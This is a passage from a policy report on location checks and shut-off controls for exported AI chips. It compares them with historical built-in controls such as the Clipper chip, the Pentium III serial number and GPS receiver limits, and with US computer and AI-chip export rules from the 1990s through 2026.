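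GeoComply calls the key "unextractable", while Tee and Happel think that someone with the chip in hand might extract it. Neither estimates the cost of extraction, which would matter to a smuggler. Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler might have to repeat the attack thousands of times. If extracting each key cost more than a $25,000 chip is worth, the expense would deter most commercial smuggling even if a laboratory could carry out the attack, but it might not deter a government that badly wanted the chips.

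Even a perfect location check would not show who is renting a chip. *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This limitation is a poor argument against using location checks to find chips that have left Singapore.

### How much risk a location check adds

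Hoefer also argues that features which make a chip "call home" would give attackers a new target and could reveal where sensitive sites are. The first objection is weaker than it sounds, because data-centre GPUs already hold secret keys, run signed firmware and prove their configuration to outside services. Cloud companies use these features to protect customers' work. An attacker who stole Nvidia's signing keys could do far more damage with a false firmware update than with a location check.

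The check would still add some risk, because each server would run another program that exchanges messages with outside machines, and any such program may contain flaws. The agent is not meant to be able to change settings, but a serious flaw might let an attacker use it to get into the server. Data centres that now keep their machines offline would take the greatest risk by connecting them, which is a good reason to let them use inspections instead.

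A database of chip locations would be the larger new risk. A foreign intelligence service that obtained it could learn where a country keeps its most valuable computers, even without precise addresses. CAIS Action Fund says companies would hold the data and tell the government only about suspected diversion. But later versions of the bill would let the Commerce Department keep a register of chips and their users, and Nvidia's tool is partly for government audits. Petrie and colleagues' proposal to report only whether a chip is in an allowed area would leave much less data to steal.

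On the available evidence, the security objection justifies limits on what a location check's software collects, how long anyone keeps the data and which sites must connect, but it does not justify rejecting a well-designed check. The objection is much stronger against a shut-off, because a successful attacker could stop the chips as well as find them.

### Tests that would settle the dispute

Independent engineers could answer most of the open questions within a year by testing the chips. Neither Nvidia nor a company selling location checks should run the tests, although Nvidia would have to provide chips and documentation. NIST would be an obvious choice, and foreign laboratories could repeat the tests for buyers who do not trust an American agency.

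The engineers could first test accuracy by placing chips at known sites, including some near borders and some on slow or congested networks, and recording how often the check approved a chip in the wrong country or raised an alarm about one in the right place. The worst errors would matter more than the median error. The engineers would need about 300 independent trials with misplaced chips, with no mistakes, to be 95 percent confident that the check would approve fewer than 1 percent of such chips, so a few successful demonstrations would not be enough.

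A second team would try to defeat the check, with full access to the chips and a budget similar to a large smuggler's. It would publish how much it cost per chip to succeed, but give the technical details only to Nvidia and the agency running the test, so that Nvidia could fix any flaw first. The tests should cover both H100s and Blackwell chips, since their protections differ.

To test the backdoor claim, auditors would need to confirm that the program customers run matches the published code, record everything it sends, and try to use it to read a model or change a chip's settings. If they found no way to read a model or change settings, the audit could settle the dispute between Nvidia and its critics over this program and give buyers evidence that did not come from Nvidia or Washington. Auditors would have to repeat the tests after each major update.

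The last test would be a trial of at least six months across tens of thousands of GPUs in working data centres. It would measure how many chips stopped responding, how many did so for innocent reasons and how much staff time each case took. A check could be accurate and secure and still fail if it produced more alarms than BIS could investigate.

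## Earlier devices with built-in controls

Earlier devices with built-in controls give some evidence of whether people will tolerate location checks on AI chips, which engineering tests of accuracy and security can't show. Both sides of the AI chip debate cite the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s, but only some of the reasons it failed apply to AI chips.

### How the Clipper chip worked

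In 1992 the telephone company AT&T announced a device that would encrypt calls on an ordinary phone. Matt Blaze, then a new security researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the US government feared criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, hurriedly drew up an alternative. The government persuaded AT&T to use the NSA's chip and agreed to buy a large number of the new devices, which sold for more than $1,000 each. AT&T recalled the original model.

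The Clinton administration announced Clipper in April 1993. The chip's cipher, Skipjack, used an 80-bit key, which allows about 17 million times as many possible keys as the 56-bit government standard of the time. In exchange for this protection, the user had to accept key escrow, an arrangement in which someone else stores a copy of the key. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes how the system worked:

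1. The factory gave each chip a permanent secret key. It split a copy of the key into two parts, one for the Commerce Department and one for the Treasury.
2. At the start of a call, the two phones agreed on a temporary key for that call.
3. The chip sent a message called the law enforcement access field, or LEAF. This contained the chip's serial number and the temporary key, encrypted with the chip's permanent key. A "family key", the same in every chip, encrypted the whole message.
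4. Police tapping the call used the family key to open the message and read the serial number.
5. With a court order, they obtained both parts of the permanent key, combined them, recovered the temporary key and decrypted the call.

Each department held one part of the key, and decrypting a call required both parts, so a corrupt official at one department could not do it alone. Some designers of AI chip licences want several regulators to share the keys for the same reason. But splitting the key between two US departments gave foreign customers no protection against the US government itself.

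### What the public and industry thought of it

In July 1993, NIST, the US government's standards body, asked for comments on Clipper's design and heard from 22 government bodies, 22 industry organisations and 276 individuals. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) reports that nearly all the comments from industry and individuals opposed the plan. In February 1994, the Secretary of Commerce followed NIST's recommendation and approved the design as a voluntary federal standard.

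The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, organised much of this opposition. It collected 225 of the 298 comments from outside government, and most of those repeated its arguments. The industry organisations' comments are more informative. Fifteen of the 22 objected that the cipher was secret, and 19 complained that the government had not explained how the escrow system would operate, as did seven federal bodies.

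Five industry organisations and 200 individuals wanted a guarantee that Clipper was not a first step towards banning other encryption. NIST answered that nobody had to use the chip and that the administration had promised not to propose laws limiting encryption. Few critics seem to have found this reassuring. Opponents of the Chip Security Act similarly fear that a location requirement would lead to stronger controls.

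Shortly after the Secretary of Commerce approved the standard, Yankelovich Partners polled 1,000 Americans for Time and CNN. *Who Should Keep the Keys?* (Elmer-DeWitt, 1994), an article in Time, reported that 80 percent opposed the Clipper chip "when informed" about it. Two-thirds said that protecting the privacy of phone calls was more important than preserving the police's ability to tap them. If both figures cover the whole sample, at least 13 percent of respondents opposed the chip but did not put privacy first.

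The margin of error on the 80 percent is only about 2.5 points, but the wording of the question could have shifted the result by much more. Elmer-DeWitt does not give the description respondents heard, and many of them had probably never thought about encryption. A pollster who stressed drug dealers and terrorists might have got a lower figure than one who stressed government eavesdropping. The two-thirds figure is easier to trust because respondents had to choose between two aims.

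The poll shows that a large majority can oppose a control when they imagine it in their own phones. It is much weaker evidence of attitudes to AI chips, which sit in data centres that most people never see. In AIPI's 2026 poll, which asked about devices belonging to others and a threat from China, most respondents supported checks.

### What sellers expected foreign buyers to do

Companies that sold equipment abroad expected to lose customers because of Clipper. According to Elmer-DeWitt, about two dozen companies and trade groups opposed the chip, and a lobbyist for Apple said industry was "unanimous" that foreign customers would not want it. Strong encryption without American access was already on sale overseas. Eight industry organisations and 28 individuals told NIST in comments that the standard would make American firms less competitive in foreign markets. NIST replied that those firms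 could still make other products.

The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, thought it "highly unlikely" that foreign governments would buy Clipper devices for secure communications, because Washington had announced that it could decrypt them. That reasoning is persuasive, but like the companies' warnings, it is an American prediction. Clipper sold so poorly in the United States that foreign buyers never really tested the prediction.

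### The flaw Matt Blaze found

The LEAF was useful to the police only if callers sent a genuine one, so a Clipper chip would not decrypt a call until it received a LEAF that passed a check. Blaze wanted to know how good the check was. The NSA gave him samples of a computer card with a similar chip and, to his surprise, agreed that he could publish his results.

A receiving chip did not have the other chip's permanent key, so it could not check whether the LEAF contained the right serial number or a usable copy of the temporary key. It could verify only a checksum, a 16-bit number calculated partly from the temporary key. There are 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, possible checksums, so about one random message in 65,536 would pass. A user could generate random messages until the chip accepted one, then send it in place of the real LEAF. The call would still be fully encrypted, and the police could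 not use the fake LEAF to decrypt it.

The New York Times put the discovery on its front page. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, issued in June 1994, pointed out that the method did not let anyone eavesdrop on a Clipper user. It also quoted Blaze's estimate that the search took 28 minutes, too long for someone waiting to make a phone call. NIST added that anyone who wanted to avoid a wiretap would find it simpler to use another device or encrypt the call a second time. This was a fair defence of the users' security, but it conceded one of the critics' main points, that criminals could easily get around Clipper.

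Nvidia cites Clipper's flaws as evidence that hackers could exploit a built-in control. The flaw Blaze discovered is poor evidence for this, because it let users evade government surveillance but did not help outside attackers. The danger from hackers came from the growing database of keys, which Blaze calls a very attractive target.

The flaw is more relevant to enforcement because a smuggler has the chip and can try an attack as often as necessary, just as a Clipper user could. The way Blaze found the flaw also supports the case for independent tests of location checks. In 1993, experts with security clearances reviewed the Skipjack cipher and found no shortcut for breaking it. The weakness was in how the chips checked each other's messages, and Blaze, an outsider, found it once he had the hardware.

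NIST said that a specialised laboratory would need one to four years and $1 million to $4 million to reverse-engineer the Clipper chip. Nobody appears to have published a similar estimate for extracting the key from an Nvidia AI processor.

### Why the government gave up

By early 1996 AT&T had sold between 10,000 and 15,000 of its phone encryption devices, according to the National Research Council. Only two of the four models contained the Clipper chip, so fewer devices had it. The model that relied on Clipper alone went mainly to US government customers. AT&T's product literature did not highlight the chip, and buyers had to know to ask about it.

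Blaze thinks key escrow would have failed even without the flaw he found. Software could by then encrypt a call or message at almost no extra cost, while Clipper required a special chip. The government would also have had to protect a database of keys that grew with every sale. He says AT&T was the only company to make a full product based on the scheme.

Officials tried several revised versions of Clipper, some under the name "key recovery", and gave up by the end of the 1990s. Their main leverage had been the rules on exporting encryption, which the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) relaxed for sales to private customers abroad. Clipper's standard remained in effect long after anyone used it, and the archived copy of NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) records that it was withdrawn as obsolete on 19 October 2015.

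Public opposition was not the only cause of Clipper's failure, and perhaps not the main one. Clipper was expensive, and it competed with cheap or free products that did not give the government access. This explanation applies only weakly to AI chips. People who disliked Clipper could download an encryption program instead, but software cannot replace an H100. A data centre operator that objects to a location check has to find another supplier with comparable chips or do without.

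The US government was also willing to buy devices with key escrow. The NSA sought 750,000 Fortezza cards, which used the same cipher and escrow agents, mainly to protect Defense Department messages. The department had little reason to worry that Washington could read its messages, so the feature that put off private buyers was not a drawback for it.

The harm that officials predicted from encryption was slow to appear. Blaze notes that police reported encryption in only six of 3,194 wiretaps in 2010, and that it never stopped them from getting evidence. They had found other ways to get it, often through the suspect's own computer. These figures cover only court-authorised wiretaps, so they leave out cases in which police expected encryption and did not apply for a wiretap. Even so, they suggest that governments should look for other means before they insist on a built-in control.

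### The Pentium III serial number

In January 1999 Intel said its new Pentium III processor would carry a unique serial number, which websites could request to help confirm who a user was. The owner could switch the feature off, but it would come back on whenever the computer restarted. Privacy groups called a boycott and turned the company's "Intel Inside" logo into "Big Brother Inside". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intel to Let Users Permanently Disable Tracking*, Intel responded within hours by promising software that would leave the number off unless the owner turned it on.

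Critics still objected. David Banisar of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which organised the boycott, said websites could force people to reveal the number by blocking anyone who didn't. His objection applies to any control that is formally optional but hard to refuse in practice, such as tracking software that a cloud company can remove only by breaking Nvidia's terms.

Businesses seem to have cared less than consumers. In CNNMoney's *Pentium III battle persists* (1999), Intel said that many makers of home computers were shipping them with the feature off, but that corporate users did not see the off-switch software as an issue. This is the seller's own account, but it is plausible because a company with thousands of computers already keeps an inventory of them, and Intel had promoted the serial number partly as a way to help with that.

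In 2000 Intel confirmed that its next processor would not have a serial number. Nextgov's *Intel* (2000) connects the decision with the privacy protests, but according to the headline in The Register (2000), Intel denied that privacy had anything to do with it. The Register article itself attributes the decision to customers' suspicion and software companies' lack of interest. If few programs used the number, Intel had little reason to keep defending it.

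In *Intel's Processor ID*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier compared the processor's identification number to the Clipper chip, because criminals would get around it while ordinary users lost privacy. He also objected that software requesting the number had no secure way to confirm the answer. The one good use he saw was tracking stolen processors, which Intel had said it would not do. Location checks on AI chips have a similar purpose, and they avoid his technical objection because the chip signs its reply with a secret key. The privacy objection remains, since the checks are still meant to let someone else identify the owner's chip.

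### Later controls in televisions, phones, graphics cards and cars

In 1996 Congress required all but the smallest new televisions sold in the United States to include a V-chip from 2000. Broadcasters send a rating with each programme, and parents can set the chip to block programmes above a rating they choose. The V-chip survived partly because it did nothing until the owner switched it on. Surveys over the following decade found that few parents had used it, and many did not know their television had one.

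Smartphone locks have been much more successful. California required smartphones made from July 2015 and sold in the state to have a lock that lets owners make a stolen phone unusable. The phone must offer the lock during set-up, but the owner can decline it. State law generally requires a government agency to get a court order before using the lock to cut off somebody's service. The wireless industry opposed a mandate at first, but its main companies then promised to provide such locks voluntarily. Nvidia changed its position on location software in a similar way.

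Police in San Francisco, New York and London reported fewer iPhone thefts after Apple introduced its lock in 2013. A lock can reduce theft by destroying a stolen phone's resale value, but only if thieves expect most phones to have it turned on. The police figures only compare thefts before and after the lock's introduction, so other factors might have contributed to the fall. Officials who were campaigning for the locks also promoted the figures. Because the fall began before California's law requiring the locks took effect, the figures are better evidence that the lock reduced theft than that the law did.

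In 2021, Nvidia built a control into its graphics cards because cryptocurrency miners were buying cards that the company wanted to sell to people who play video games. The new cards detected the calculations used to mine the cryptocurrency ether, and Nvidia said the cards would perform them at about half speed. Many players welcomed the limit. Nvidia sold separate processors for mining.

The limiter worked poorly against people who had money at stake. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released a test version of its software that removed the limit on one model. Hackers who stole company data in early 2022 demanded that Nvidia drop the limiter, and a few months later a mining software company claimed to have defeated it completely. The Ethereum network stopped using miners that September, and Nvidia soon removed the limit itself. The limiter is the closest precedent for a chip that recognises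 a forbidden workload and slows down. Nvidia managed to ship such a control widely, but determined users could beat an early version in little more than a year.

The drunk-driving rule has provoked a political fight before drivers have seen the technology. A 2021 law directed the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to require new cars to detect an impaired driver and "prevent or limit" driving. Opponents, including Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, call this a kill switch. In 2023 the House narrowly rejected Massie's attempt to block funding for the requirement. The agency missed the law's November 2024 deadline for a final rule.

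The car would detect the problem and respond by itself, so the law does not require a remote command. Opponents reasonably object that a false reading could strand a sober driver and that the law says little about who may see the data. Much of the public argument, nevertheless, has been about police or officials switching off cars from a distance. A clause in the Chip Security Act saying that it does not direct anyone to require a kill switch may therefore do less to calm suspicion than its drafters hope.

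### Which features go with acceptance

| Device | Who holds the control | Who mainly benefits | Reports or disables | Can the owner refuse? | Did the public notice? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip | US government | Police; users also get encryption | Reports: opens calls to police | Yes, by using another device | Yes, with strong opposition | Abandoned |
| Pentium III serial number | Intel at first, then the owner | Online sellers and IT managers | Reports | Yes, though websites could insist | Yes, with a boycott | Dropped after one generation |
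| V-chip | Owner | Parents | Disables: blocks programmes | Yes | Barely, once in use | Still required; little used |
| Smartphone lock | Owner | Owner | Disables | Yes | Yes, mostly with approval | Standard feature |
| Nvidia mining limiter | Nvidia | Nvidia and video game players | Disables: slows mining | No, except by defeating it | Mainly players and miners | Removed after about 18 months |
| Drunk-driving technology | The car's own system | Other road users and the driver | Disables | No, under the planned rule | Yes, as a "kill switch" | Rule overdue |

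In these cases, people were more accepting of built-in controls that the owner operated and benefited from. The smartphone lock meets both conditions and is the clearest success. Clipper gave its users strong encryption, but they could get that elsewhere without the government holding a key.

Public acceptance of a built-in control depends less than one might expect on whether it can disable the device. The Clipper chip and the Pentium III serial number could not disable anything, yet both failed. People accept the smartphone lock, which can make an expensive phone useless, because they decide when to activate it. Buyers may therefore reject an AI chip despite a promise that it will only report its location.

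Letting people refuse did not prevent the failure of Clipper or the Pentium III serial number either. Clipper was voluntary from the start, and Intel soon turned the serial number off by default. Critics doubted that people would still be free to refuse once these features were common. Owners can also refuse the V-chip and the smartphone lock, but they lose only the protection if they do.

Public attention can help or hurt a built-in control. It hurt the Pentium III feature, while publicity about thefts helped the campaign for phone locks. The V-chip met little resistance once it was in televisions, largely because people ignored it, so the lack of resistance doesn't show that they wanted it.

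These cases cannot prove a rule. Five features with two possible values each give 32 combinations, and six devices can cover at most six of them. The V-chip and the smartphone lock both combine owner control with owner benefit, so the cases cannot show which matters more. People also remember Clipper because it caused a fight, so a list of famous controls will include too many that people noticed and resisted.

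But some less famous controls have lasted even though they serve the authorities and users cannot opt out. Elmer-DeWitt mentions a bill, debated at the same time as Clipper, to make telephone companies keep their digital networks easy for the police to tap. It became law in October 1994 and is still in force. Many colour laser printers also mark each page with tiny yellow dots that can identify the machine, a feature meant to help catch counterfeiters. Most owners have never heard of the dots and cannot switch them off.

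The wiretap law and the printer dots both lasted, although they gave owners neither control nor an obvious benefit. The law placed duties on a few telephone companies, and a few manufacturers added the dots, so neither measure needed ordinary customers to agree. The wiretap law still created a security risk, as the Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon reportedly reached systems that American telephone companies used for lawful wiretaps.

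### What the comparison suggests for location verification

A mandatory location check would share some of Clipper's unpopular features. It would mainly serve the US government, and foreign buyers could not get the chip without it. But it would be much less intrusive, because a well-designed check would reveal only a machine's approximate location, whereas Clipper gave the police access to private conversations. Its method also need not be secret, which would avoid the objection most industry groups made to Clipper's secrecy.

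American consumers are unlikely to boycott Nvidia over a program in a Malaysian data centre. The wiretap law is a better comparison than the Pentium III, because only a few companies would have to comply, and they could negotiate the details and pass on the costs. Resistance is more likely to come from foreign buyers, including governments that can do more than switch off a setting, and from firms that fear losing those buyers.

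Supporters could make the check more acceptable by giving buyers something in return. A data centre might value help in finding stolen chips, the one use Schneier approved of for Intel's serial number. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already warns customers about overheating and faults. Faster export licences would probably matter more to most buyers. Without them, an honest operator would gain little from the check beyond what a good inventory already provides.

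The V-chip suggests that a mandate could also fail if exporters complied by installing a check on every chip but nobody investigated the ones that stopped replying. Lawmakers could then claim success based on the number of chips with the feature. A better measure would be how many missing chips officials investigated and how many they found in the wrong country.

### What it suggests for a shut-off

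Support for a shut-off depends almost entirely on who controls it. A data centre that could disable its own stolen chips would be much like a phone owner who can disable a stolen phone, and might pay for the feature. Nvidia's objection to kill switches does not apply here, since the company accepts software that the user controls.

A shut-off controlled by the chip's owner would do little against smuggling. The owner of a stolen phone wants it disabled, but in the smuggling schemes that American prosecutors describe, the company that buys the chips is often part of the plot and would never send the command. A shut-off meant to enforce export rules has to work against whoever possesses the chip, so it cannot give owners the control that made phone locks popular.

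A shut-off controlled by the US government would have Clipper's main political weakness and would also give the government the power to stop a customer's business. None of the six devices gave an outside government that power over a working machine. The closest case in public debate is the drunk-driving rule, which has drawn fierce opposition even though it does not call for a remote command. Americans might still accept a shut-off on chips in other countries, since the risk would fall on foreign buyers, who would have good reason to refuse.

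Nvidia's mining limiter is a partial exception, because the company restricted what some customers could do with their own cards and many others approved, since it left more cards for them. A limit on AI training might likewise win support from people who expected it to make them safer, but developers who lost a training run would have at least as much reason as the miners to break it. Nvidia also chose its limit and could drop it when it no longer served a purpose. A government shut-off would need rules for when officials could use it and how owners could appeal, much as California's phone law requires a court order.

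## Earlier export controls on computers and chips

In November 1997 Congress ordered the Commerce Department to inspect every powerful American computer exported to China, Russia and 48 other countries to check that the right people were using it. The order is the closest precedent for the Chip Security Act. In the first year officials reached about a quarter of the machines, and only one in China. A reporting rule that grew out of the order is still in force. The rules on AI chips since 2022 have changed much more often, partly because presidents made them without Congress.

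### Supercomputers that became ordinary

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee, or CoCom, to agree on what to keep from the Soviet bloc, and members could block one another's exports. Supercomputers were simple to control at first because few existed and American firms made almost all of them, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a briefing for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). In 1984 the United States agreed with Japan, the other main maker of supercomputers, to coordinate sales to third countries.

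Officials measured a computer's power in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The table shows the limit above which exporters needed a licence to sell to civilian buyers in countries of concern such as China or Russia. From 1996 to 2000, a lower limit applied to military buyers.

| Date | Licence needed above |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
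| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| October 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. Ordinary computers improved nearly as fast. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, or 30 to 60 times the 1992 threshold for a supercomputer. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) attributed the October 2000 increase to continuing technological progress.

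In *Export Controls*, Johnson (2000) testified about these increases for Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office, GAO). He said the government had raised the limits because it believed the machines were too common to control, but it had based that belief on manufacturers' forecasts of their next products, not on actual sales. It had also never said clearly which military uses it wanted to prevent. Engineers had designed the Joint Strike Fighter, now the F-35, on computers of 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS, and by 2000 a Russian or Chinese military buyer could get such a machine without a licence. The president's report acknowledged that some of the computers newly freed from controls had important military uses and would have needed controls if they were rarer.

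Buyers could also get around the limits by linking smaller machines. American companies could sell processors of up to 3,500 MTOPS to civilian buyers in China and Russia without a licence, and the software to run many of them together was free online. A House committee reported in 1999 that Chinese users were combining less powerful computers. Today's AI rules apply to the chip as well as the finished machine, which makes this workaround harder.

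### The duty to visit exported computers

In 1996 the US government let exporters sell computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence to buyers in countries of concern, if the exporters themselves judged the buyers to be civilian. Russia reportedly evaded the rules to obtain 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons centre, and a Sun Microsystems computer ended up at a Chinese military research institute. The Sun computer went back to the United States in 1997. Russia agreed to move the IBM computers to a commercial centre only after two years of talks.

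Congress responded in the defence act for fiscal year 1998. Exporters had to give the Commerce Department ten days' notice before selling a computer of more than 2,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in any of the 50 countries. If a reviewing agency objected, the exporter needed a licence. After delivery, the department had to visit every such computer, whether or not the sale had needed a licence.

The advance notices led to some sales being blocked. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) counted 938 notices in about 13 months, of which agencies let 828 go ahead and objected to 101. The objections led to only six formal refusals, but 79 applications went back to the exporter without a decision, which also blocked the sale. Nine objections concerned buyers who had earlier received computers without a licence. The Commerce Department said these were under 3 percent of such earlier sales, while GAO took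 them as evidence that the reviews could identify suspicious buyers.

The visits went much less well. The table covers computers exported in the first year after the law passed.

| Destination | Computers exported | Visits completed |
|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 |
| Israel | 82 | 42 |
| Russia | 33 | 21 |
| India | 29 | 20 |
| Other countries | 55 | 20 |
| Total | 390 | 104 |

All 104 completed visits had a favourable result, meaning officials saw the computer and found nothing inconsistent with the terms of its export. During another check, still open, they found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user. So the visits could catch diversion, but nobody can estimate its extent from these figures because officials had seen so few of the machines in China.

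China refused visits to anything shipped before June 1998, citing its sovereignty. That ruled out 105 computers. Under an arrangement made that month, it would consider American requests on terms that Johnson lists:

- The requests did not bind China, which could decide when a check took place and whether to allow it at all.
- A Chinese ministry would carry out the check, and American officials could attend only if invited.
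- No check could take place more than six months after the computer arrived.

Another 82 computers fell outside this arrangement because they had no Chinese certificate naming the final user. American rules did not require exporters to get one until February 1999.

Even a successful visit showed mainly where a computer was. Officials were supposed to ask what it was doing and whether anyone could use it remotely, but Energy Department officials told GAO that users could easily hide its activity. Finding out would have required experts to examine the computer's internal data, which was expensive and intrusive. A location check on an AI chip likewise doesn't show what the chip is doing.

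### How the duty lasted while the checks fell behind

The Commerce Department complained that the visits took agents away from investigations and warned that it would soon be unable to make them all. By January 2002 it had a backlog of about 700 visits, although some of the computers were no longer powerful enough to need controls. Congress had originally kept the threshold for visits at 2,000 MTOPS even as the licensing limits rose, so officials had to check on computers that anyone could now buy. In 1999 Congress let that threshold rise too.

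President Clinton recommended repealing the computer requirements in January 2001 because he thought there was no longer a meaningful way to set the limits, but the law obliged him to keep the requirements. In May 2003 the House rejected a repeal by 217 votes to 207. By about 2004, the Bureau of Industry and Security was asking for reports after delivery only on licensed computers above 190,000 MTOPS, 95 times the law's original threshold. In 2011 the president was still sending Congress the justifications the act required, according to the Federal Register (2011). As of July 2026, the regulations still required exporters to report sales of high-performance computers, but only above a threshold that officials can raise (eCFR, *High performance computers*).

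Writing the requirement into statute therefore protected it from presidents who disliked it, but did not provide enough inspectors or get them into Chinese buildings. Congress could likewise keep the Chip Security Act for decades while the Commerce Department reduced what companies had to do under it.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2004) found weaknesses in checks on all kinds of goods with both civilian and military uses, not only computers. Between 2000 and 2002 the Commerce Department approved 7,680 licences for countries of concern and completed checks on 428 of them, or about 6 percent. Officials gave a favourable rating in 62 checks although no agent had seen the item, sometimes because it was in another city or had become part of another product. Companies could still get another licence after a bad result, and Commerce officials said that no closed enforcement case had begun with a check.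 The checks may still have deterred some buyers, but GAO could not measure this.

The department's later "validated end-user" programme also offered easier trade in return for inspections. Approved Chinese buyers could receive some goods without the usual visits if they agreed to reviews of their records and sites. GAO found that the department had not agreed with China on how the site reviews would work, according to eWeek. This is a warning for supporters who expect location checks to bring easier exports, because the government can grant the benefit before it has secured the verification meant to justify it.

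BIS still has trouble choosing what to inspect. The Commerce Department's inspector general reported in May that BIS specialists used different methods to pick high-risk shipments and screened them manually (Commerce Department OIG, 2026). In June, the inspector general's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts to Combat* (2026) concluded that the bureau had done too little to make exporters and buyers follow its rules on sales to China and Hong Kong.

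The Chip Security Act would avoid some of these problems. Exporters would arrange the checks, and American officials would not need to visit a chip that can respond to a timed message. Most of the chips it covers would also go to friendlier countries. Outside China, officials visited just over half of the exported computers in the first year, and GAO found in 2004 that Hong Kong let them check whatever they liked. But if companies comply mainly through site audits, the checks will still depend on local cooperation and on someone having time to visit.

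### Limits built into navigation receivers

An older export control led manufacturers to build limits into satellite-navigation receivers. Anyone can use the signals from America's Global Positioning System (GPS) for free, so a civilian receiver could in principle guide a missile. For many years American rules treated a receiver as a military item if it could navigate above 60,000 feet (about 18 km) and at 1,000 knots (about 1,850 km/h) or more. Manufacturers that wanted to sell freely programmed their receivers to stop giving a position under those conditions.

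An airliner flies at about 12 km and 900 km/h, so almost no civilian reaches the limit. People who launch weather balloons sometimes do, because some manufacturers made their receivers stop working above either the height or the speed limit, although the rule only required this when both were exceeded. Satellite builders can buy unrestricted receivers but may need a licence. Current American rules for receivers on aircraft and missiles use a speed of 600 metres per second (about 2,160 km/h), in line with the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of countries that coordinate exports of missile technology.

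The receiver limit has caused little public dispute, even though it disables the device and the owner cannot switch it off. This makes it an exception to the pattern in which people accept controls that they operate themselves. The receiver measures its own speed and height, so the limit works without a remote command and without sending anything to a government.

It is hard to know how well the limit works. A skilled engineer can write software that processes satellite signals without the limit, and China and Russia have their own navigation satellites. The limit probably matters most against groups that have to use ordinary commercial parts.

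Missiles can be identified by their speed, but no similar measure separates illicit uses of AI chips from legitimate ones. A smuggled chip in China may do the same work as a legal one in Malaysia. A limit on cluster size comes closest, because few legitimate users need tens of thousands of chips, but those few are the chip industry's most important customers.

### AI chip rules since 2022

On 7 October 2022 BIS introduced a licence requirement for selling China chips that both scored at least 4,800 for computing speed and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The data-exchange threshold was meant to make it harder to link many chips into one large machine.

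Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds for restriction, one for computing speed and one for data transfer speed. The company soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second, and later made a similar version of the H100. Both new chips computed as fast as the originals but were legal to sell because they fell below the data transfer threshold.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test, kept the 4,800 limit and added tests of performance density, which is the computing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The density tests made it harder to avoid the rules by selling a larger number of small, efficient chips. Burga divides chips under these rules into those that need a regular licence, those that need prior notice to BIS and its approval, and those with neither requirement.

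Nvidia designed the H20 to fit into the last category. A chip's score is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H20 can perform about 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 148 × 16 = 2,368. Dividing that score by the chip's area, about 814 square millimetres, gives a density of 2.9.

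| | H100 | H20 | 2023 limit the H20 had to stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing score | About 15,800 | 2,368 | 2,400 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Memory speed, terabytes per second | 3.35 | 4.0 | None |
| Link speed, gigabytes per second | 900 | 900 | None |

Nvidia's H20 chip would have needed BIS's approval for sale to China if its computing speed had been 1.4 percent higher. To stay under the threshold, Nvidia gave it only about 15 percent of the H100's computing speed. The threshold didn't measure memory speed, though, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's. Memory speed often determines how quickly a chip can run a finished AI model, so the H20 was a poor substitute for the H100 in training models but a good one in answering users' questions.

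#### The global rule of January 2025

In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued a rule covering AI chips worldwide. It put 18 close partners in the least restricted group and limited how many chips most other countries could receive. Companies in those countries could get more chips by becoming approved data centre operators. As Burga notes, they first had to be able to verify that the chips had not left the approved country, and the rule named signal-delay checks as one possible method.

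This rule was an early attempt to offer access to chips in exchange for location checks, but nobody found out whether it would work. On 13 May 2025, the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. The older controls on China stayed in force.

Companies and officials have still disagreed about how far those controls reach. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department issued guidance that sales of high-end AI chips to Chinese subsidiaries outside China require a licence. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), a brief from a hawkish Washington think tank, argues that American companies may have made such sales for more than a year. Its main evidence is that the guidance let firms keep using components they had already bought, which suggests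 that such sales took place but does not show how many there were.

#### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. The requirement also applied to other chips that matched the H20's memory or link speed, which the 2023 limits had not covered. Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge for chips and supplies it no longer expected to use, which shows how much a company can lose by designing a product around a threshold that the government later changes.

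Three months later the administration said it would grant the licences after all. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales to China. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 percent.

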